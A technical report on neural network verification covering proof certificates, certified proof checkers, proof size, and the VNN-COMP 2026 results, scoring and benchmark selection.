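Verifiers are large programs optimised for speed, and *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) calls directly verifying a mature one close to infeasible. A verifier can instead produce a proof certificate, such as a branch-and-bound proof tree, so that users only have to trust the much simpler program that checks the certificate.

The one-pixel network gives an example of a proof at one end point of the tree. When t ≥ 0, the first neuron outputs t and the relaxation gives h2 ≤ 0.8t. A counterexample would also need 0.3 + t − h2 ≤ 0. Adding these two inequalities gives 0.3 + 0.2t ≤ 0, and adding 0.2 times −t ≤ 0 leaves 0.3 ≤ 0, which is false. The certificate for this case only has to list the multipliers 1, 1 and 0.2. Finding them may require a linear-program solver, but checking them takes a few multiplications and additions.

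The checker must also confirm every intermediate result, such as h2 ≤ 0.8t. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) describes a checker that tests whether each one follows from a permitted rule and whether the recorded problem matches the original. If one case fails, the user receives a warning, and another solver's proof of that case can replace the faulty part. Such a check should catch an error like the one in auto_LiRPA, because a bound computed for the wrong network would not follow from the recorded constraints.

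A proof checker can also be wrong. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) notes that Marabou's built-in checker uses floating-point arithmetic, which can introduce rounding errors. *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023) presents a checker that avoids these errors by using arbitrary-precision arithmetic, which makes it slower. The checker is written in Imandra, which could also be used to prove it correct, and by 2025 this line of work had produced the first certified checker for neural network verification. A certificate still describes the network in exact arithmetic, so it does not protect against the deployment attacks of Szász and colleagues.

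Proof size is the main practical obstacle. The longest quadrotor run of *Clip-and-Verify* had 2.6 billion subproblems. If each split created two cases, about half of the subproblems would not be split further and would each need a proof. At one kilobyte per proof, that is about 1.3 terabytes. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* presents methods for removing facts the verifier learned during the search but did not need for the proof. The best method made proofs 37% to 82% smaller and cut checking time by 30% to 88%, but added 7% to 20% to the verifier's running time. Even an 82% reduction would leave the quadrotor proof at more than 200 gigabytes. The competition's organisers name mandatory proofs as a longer-term goal, but in 2026 they still accepted a claim of robustness without one.

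## Results from the verification competition

In VNN-COMP, the annual verification competition, each team sets up its own tool and the organisers run all the tools on the same problems, whereas in most of the timing experiments developers ran their rivals' verifiers themselves. The first VNN-COMP took place in 2020, a year after a workshop that laid the groundwork for it. The organisers presented the results of the seventh competition in Lisbon on 24 July 2026.

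α,β-CROWN won, as it had in 2025. Vibecheck, a new tool from Stony Brook University, came second. Its developers built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, and the organisers judged none of its answers wrong. Ladner and colleagues report these results for the top five tools on the regular track, which had 3,373 problems in 24 benchmarks:

| Verifier | Score | Proved | Refuted | Wrong answers |
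|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,028 | 963 | 0 |

The wrong answers include cases where a tool reported a counterexample but did not supply it. α,β-CROWN solved 94% of the problems. It also won the extended track, which consisted of six more benchmarks, ahead of Vibecheck and PyRAT.

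The tools differ more in how many properties they prove than in how many they refute. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, runs a gradient attack, then computes linear bounds, and stops if these prove nothing. It never splits a problem into subproblems, as branch and bound does. On the 16 regular benchmarks where it solved anything, it found 93% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but only 34% as many proofs. Most of those counterexamples came from one benchmark, safeNLP, and without it the figures are 81% and 32%. A simple attack therefore finds most of the known counterexamples, and verifiers need branch and bound mainly for proofs.

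### Rules and scoring

Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. Whoever proposes a benchmark sets its time limits, which can total at most six hours. Each team picks one of three rented Amazon machines of equal cost. Two have a GPU, and the third has more CPUs instead. In 2026, 10 of the 13 tools ran on the same type of GPU machine.

A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, loses 150 for a wrong answer, and gets nothing for an inconclusive run or for finishing early. The organisers then scale the points on each benchmark to give the best tool 100, so a benchmark with 12 problems counts as much as one with 1,080.

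The penalty for wrong answers decided third place in 2026. On safeNLP, a sentence-classification benchmark, NeuralSAT solved 963 of 1,080 problems but gave 86 wrong answers. Its score was 9,630 − 12,900 = −3,270 points, which the organisers counted as zero. If NeuralSAT had answered "unknown" on those 86 problems, it would have scored 89.2 on the benchmark and finished about one point ahead of PyRAT overall.

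The 2025 competition used the same point system and the same choice of machines, with 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks. Kaulen and colleagues rank α,β-CROWN first, NeuralSAT second and PyRAT third, followed by CORA, NNV, nnenum and SobolBox.

### A camera movement as 5,376 intervals

Three regular benchmarks in 2026 concerned camera movement, generated road scenes and learned shear. Each entry below gives the number of problems proved, refuted and unsolved, in that order:

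| Verifier | MetaRoom (100 problems) | cGAN (21 problems) | Learned shear (72 problems) |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 93 / 6 / 1 | 8 / 12 / 1 | 64 / 8 / 0 |
| Vibecheck | 93 / 6 / 1 | 8 / 12 / 1 | 64 / 8 / 0 |
| PyRAT | 93 / 5 / 2 | 8 / 11 / 2 | 64 / 8 / 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 92 / 6 / 2 | 4 / 12 / 5 | 64 / 8 / 0 |

MetaRoom comes from a dataset of indoor objects for robots. Its networks assign one of 20 labels to a 32-by-56-pixel colour image while the camera shifts along one axis or turns about another. Software renders the image for each camera position from a dense point cloud.

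Each movement has one parameter, but the competition problems omit it. The proposers computed the lowest and highest value of each pixel's colours over the range of movement, and the verifier receives only these intervals. An image of 32 × 56 pixels with three colour values per pixel has 5,376 intervals, and the verifier must cover every combination of values within them.

A proof for all these combinations also covers the camera movement, provided that the intervals are correct. A counterexample, however, may be a picture that no camera position produces, as with the blur method that treated pixels as independent. Running the network on the picture doesn't show whether a camera could produce it. The six refutations are therefore inconclusive about transformational robustness.

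The movements in MetaRoom are tiny, which helps explain the 93 proofs out of 100 when rotation verifiers that used one interval per pixel proved very little. The proposers give 0.00001 metres and 0.00025 degrees as examples. Durand and colleagues tested five-degree turns, which are 20,000 times as large. If the picture spanned 56 degrees from side to side, each pixel would cover one degree, and a 0.00025-degree turn would shift the picture by about 1/4,000 of a pixel. Most intervals would then be very narrow and leave few neurons unstable.

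### Benchmarks with generated images

The cGAN benchmark checks an image generator that produces the view from a car with another vehicle ahead. One input sets the distance to that vehicle, and four more vary the surroundings. A second network, the discriminator, takes the image and estimates the distance. The verifier treats the two as a single network with five inputs, although the image passed between them has 32 by 32 or 64 by 64 pixels.

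The estimated distance must stay within an interval slightly wider than the requested one. For example, if the requested distance can be anything from 20 to 21 metres, the estimate might have to stay between 19 and 22. This property is closer to the patent application's definition, which allows the output to vary within a tolerance, than to a requirement that the label stay the same. Unlike in MetaRoom, every counterexample corresponds to a picture that the generator draws, but the fault may lie in either network. A proof does not cover photographs from a real car.

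cGAN has the fewest inputs of the three benchmarks, yet it was the hardest to prove anything about. NNV, CORA, n2v and nnenum found between 1 and 11 counterexamples each and no proofs. The networks have up to 68 million weights, and some contain a vision transformer. Even for a small box of inputs, the verifier has to carry its bounds through the whole generator and then the discriminator, and the bounds can loosen at every layer.

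SobolBox received credit for nine cGAN proofs, one more than α,β-CROWN. It only samples the network, and its developer describes its robustness claims as unsound, but the claims counted as correct because no tool produced a valid counterexample. SobolBox still ended with a negative total because of two wrong answers on other cGAN problems.

The shear benchmark uses a generative model that has learned the transformation from examples. The model takes an MNIST digit and a short latent code and outputs a sheared digit, which goes to the classifier. Another network computes a central code for each digit. The verifier has to prove that the classifier gives the correct label for every code in a ball around that centre.

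Ladner and colleagues list 792 inputs for this benchmark, but 784 of them appear to be the pixels of the original digit, which stay fixed, so only eight inputs vary. Six tools solved all 72 problems. SuperSimple found 53 of the 64 proofs and all 8 counterexamples without splitting, so most of these problems need hardly any search.

LinearizeNN also places a generator in front of another network, a controller that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. The combined network has four inputs, two for the aircraft's position and heading and two for the surroundings. The property requires the controller's output to stay close to that of a simpler linear model. Nine tools received full marks on the benchmark's 60 problems.

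### Solved shares and the number of inputs

The next table covers 13 of the 24 regular benchmarks, ordered by the number of inputs that can vary. The time limit is the average per problem, and the last two columns give the percentage of problems solved.

| Benchmark | Varying inputs | Weights | Time limit | α,β-CROWN | PyRAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TLLVerifyBench | 2 | 17,000 to 67 million | 600 s | 100% | 100% |
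| LinearizeNN | 4 | 203,000 | 900 s | 100% | 100% |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 13,000 | 116 s | 100% | 100% |
| cGAN | 5 | 500,000 to 68 million | 1,029 s | 95% | 90% |
| LSNC-ReLU | 6 | 275 | 27 s | 100% | 10% |
| Learned shear | 8 | 342,000 to 855,000 | 300 s | 100% | 100% |
| safeNLP | 30 | 4,000 | 20 s | 100% | 97% |
| CORA | 784 or 3,072 | 575,000 or 1.1 million | 30 s | 84% | 83% |
| CIFAR-100 | 3,072 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 100 s | 80% | 60% |
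| ViT | 3,072 | 68,000 to 76,000 | 100 s | 62% | 35% |
| MetaRoom | 5,376 | 466,000 to 7.4 million | 209 s | 99% | 98% |
| TinyImageNet | 9,408 | 3.6 million | 100 s | 89% | 55% |
| VGGNet16 | 1 to 150,528 | 138 million | 1,200 s | 100% | 83% |

Verifiers usually finish on problems with few inputs. Seven regular benchmarks have at most eight varying inputs, and α,β-CROWN solved 462 of their 463 problems. On eleven other regular benchmarks, which use only networks with at least 784 inputs, it solved 1,078 of 1,285 problems, or 84%. These eleven benchmarks contain 207 of the 209 problems it failed to solve.

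Problems with few inputs still require a search, but the search usually finishes. On ACAS Xu, SuperSimple proved 54 problems without splitting, while α,β-CROWN proved 139, usually in less than three seconds each. On LinearizeNN, SuperSimple proved 14 and α,β-CROWN proved 59. On CIFAR-100, where all 3,072 inputs can vary, SuperSimple proved none, while α,β-CROWN proved 127 and left 40 unsolved.

A problem with few inputs can still be hard, as in LSNC-ReLU, which concerns the stability of a quadrotor controller. Its network has only 275 weights, the fewest in the table. Only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved any of its problems, though PyRAT found 8 of the 12 counterexamples. With loose bounds, a verifier may have to divide even a six-input domain into millions of boxes. The 27-second time limit probably contributed too, as a slower verifier might have finished with more time.

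Verifiers can sometimes finish even when a network has many inputs. MetaRoom has more inputs than CIFAR-100, but its intervals are probably much narrower. MalBeWare, a malware classification benchmark with about 4,000 inputs, hardly needs splitting, since SuperSimple solved 149 of its 150 problems. VGGNet16 has a single network with 138 million weights, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties. Some of those properties let only one pixel vary, while others let all 150,528 input values vary.

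The number of weights in a network is a poor predictor of how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN solved a smaller share of the problems in ViT than in CIFAR-100, although the ViT networks have about a fortieth as many weights, with the same number of inputs and the same time limit. ViT contains small vision transformers, in which the verifier has to bound products and exponentials as well as ReLU neurons. The proposers of the two sets also selected their problems differently.

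### Who chooses the problems

These comparisons are observational. Nobody varied the number of inputs while keeping everything else fixed, and several of the people involved make choices that affect the share of instances solved.

Benchmark proposers choose the time limits. The average limit ranges from 20 seconds on safeNLP to an hour on one extended benchmark, and the limits for LinearizeNN add up to 15 hours, despite the six-hour rule. CORA's proposers set a short limit to encourage fast verification. Longer limits can change how many problems a tool solves. For example, on one problem about networks with certified training, α,β-CROWN found a proof after 481 seconds, and no other tool solved it.

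Some proposers remove easy problems from their benchmarks. For CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, the α,β-CROWN team discarded every image that a basic linear-bound method could verify, which helps explain why SuperSimple proved nothing on either. For ViT, the team also discarded images for which a strong attack found a counterexample, whereas some of those remain in CIFAR-100. Excluding the 33 CIFAR-100 problems that it refuted, α,β-CROWN proved 76% of the remaining problems, compared with 62% on ViT, so the gap is slightly narrower than the one in the table.

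The benchmark on certified training shows how much the choice of problems can affect a verifier's results. Its proposer ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 images for each of six networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, and 95% of the 60,000 runs finished within the limit. He then picked ten problems per network, including three that had timed out and three that had taken between 100 and 1,000 seconds. In the competition, α,β-CROWN solved 63% of these 60 problems. The networks and the type of property were the same, so the drop from 95% to 63% comes mainly from the choice of images, along with the shorter time limits.

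Some teams also tune their tools to each benchmark. PyRAT can use a different mode for each one, and the NNV team adapts its approach, whereas the NeuralSAT team reports no tuning. *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation* (Wooding, 2026) sets a deadline of 8 May for new benchmarks and 30 June for final tool scripts, which leaves teams time to make such adjustments. Many benchmarks return from earlier years, so experienced teams have had much longer to prepare for them. The organisers list reducing tuning among their ideas for future competitions.

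A benchmark enters the regular track, which determines the main ranking, if at least half of the participants vote for it, and each team has an incentive to vote for problems that its own tool can solve. Seven benchmarks from the 2025 extended track, including ViT and LSNC-ReLU, moved to the regular track in 2026. Despite this incentive, the regular track included a difficult traffic-sign benchmark on which only three tools solved anything, and none of them found a proof.

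Participants also propose benchmarks. The α,β-CROWN team contributed seven of the 24 regular ones, and researchers at Stony Brook, where Vibecheck was developed, contributed three. A team that knows its tool's strengths can easily choose problems that suit it without meaning to. Still, the two tools tied on LSNC-ReLU, which the α,β-CROWN team proposed, and on cGAN, which came from Stony Brook.

The proof counts depend on claims that nobody checks. On ViT, the tool ACT claimed proofs for all 200 problems, 77 more than α,β-CROWN, and received full marks. The filtering had removed most of the problems on which another tool could have contradicted it, as it had for Marabou's unsound proofs in 2023. ACT's proofs may be correct, but it gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks, so its ViT result needs independent confirmation.

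MetaRoom would allow a more controlled comparison, because researchers could verify the same networks over the same camera movements twice, once with 5,376 separate intervals and once with the camera position as the only input. The second version would require a sound way to describe how the picture depends on the camera position, but it would show whether the camera can produce any of the six counterexamples.
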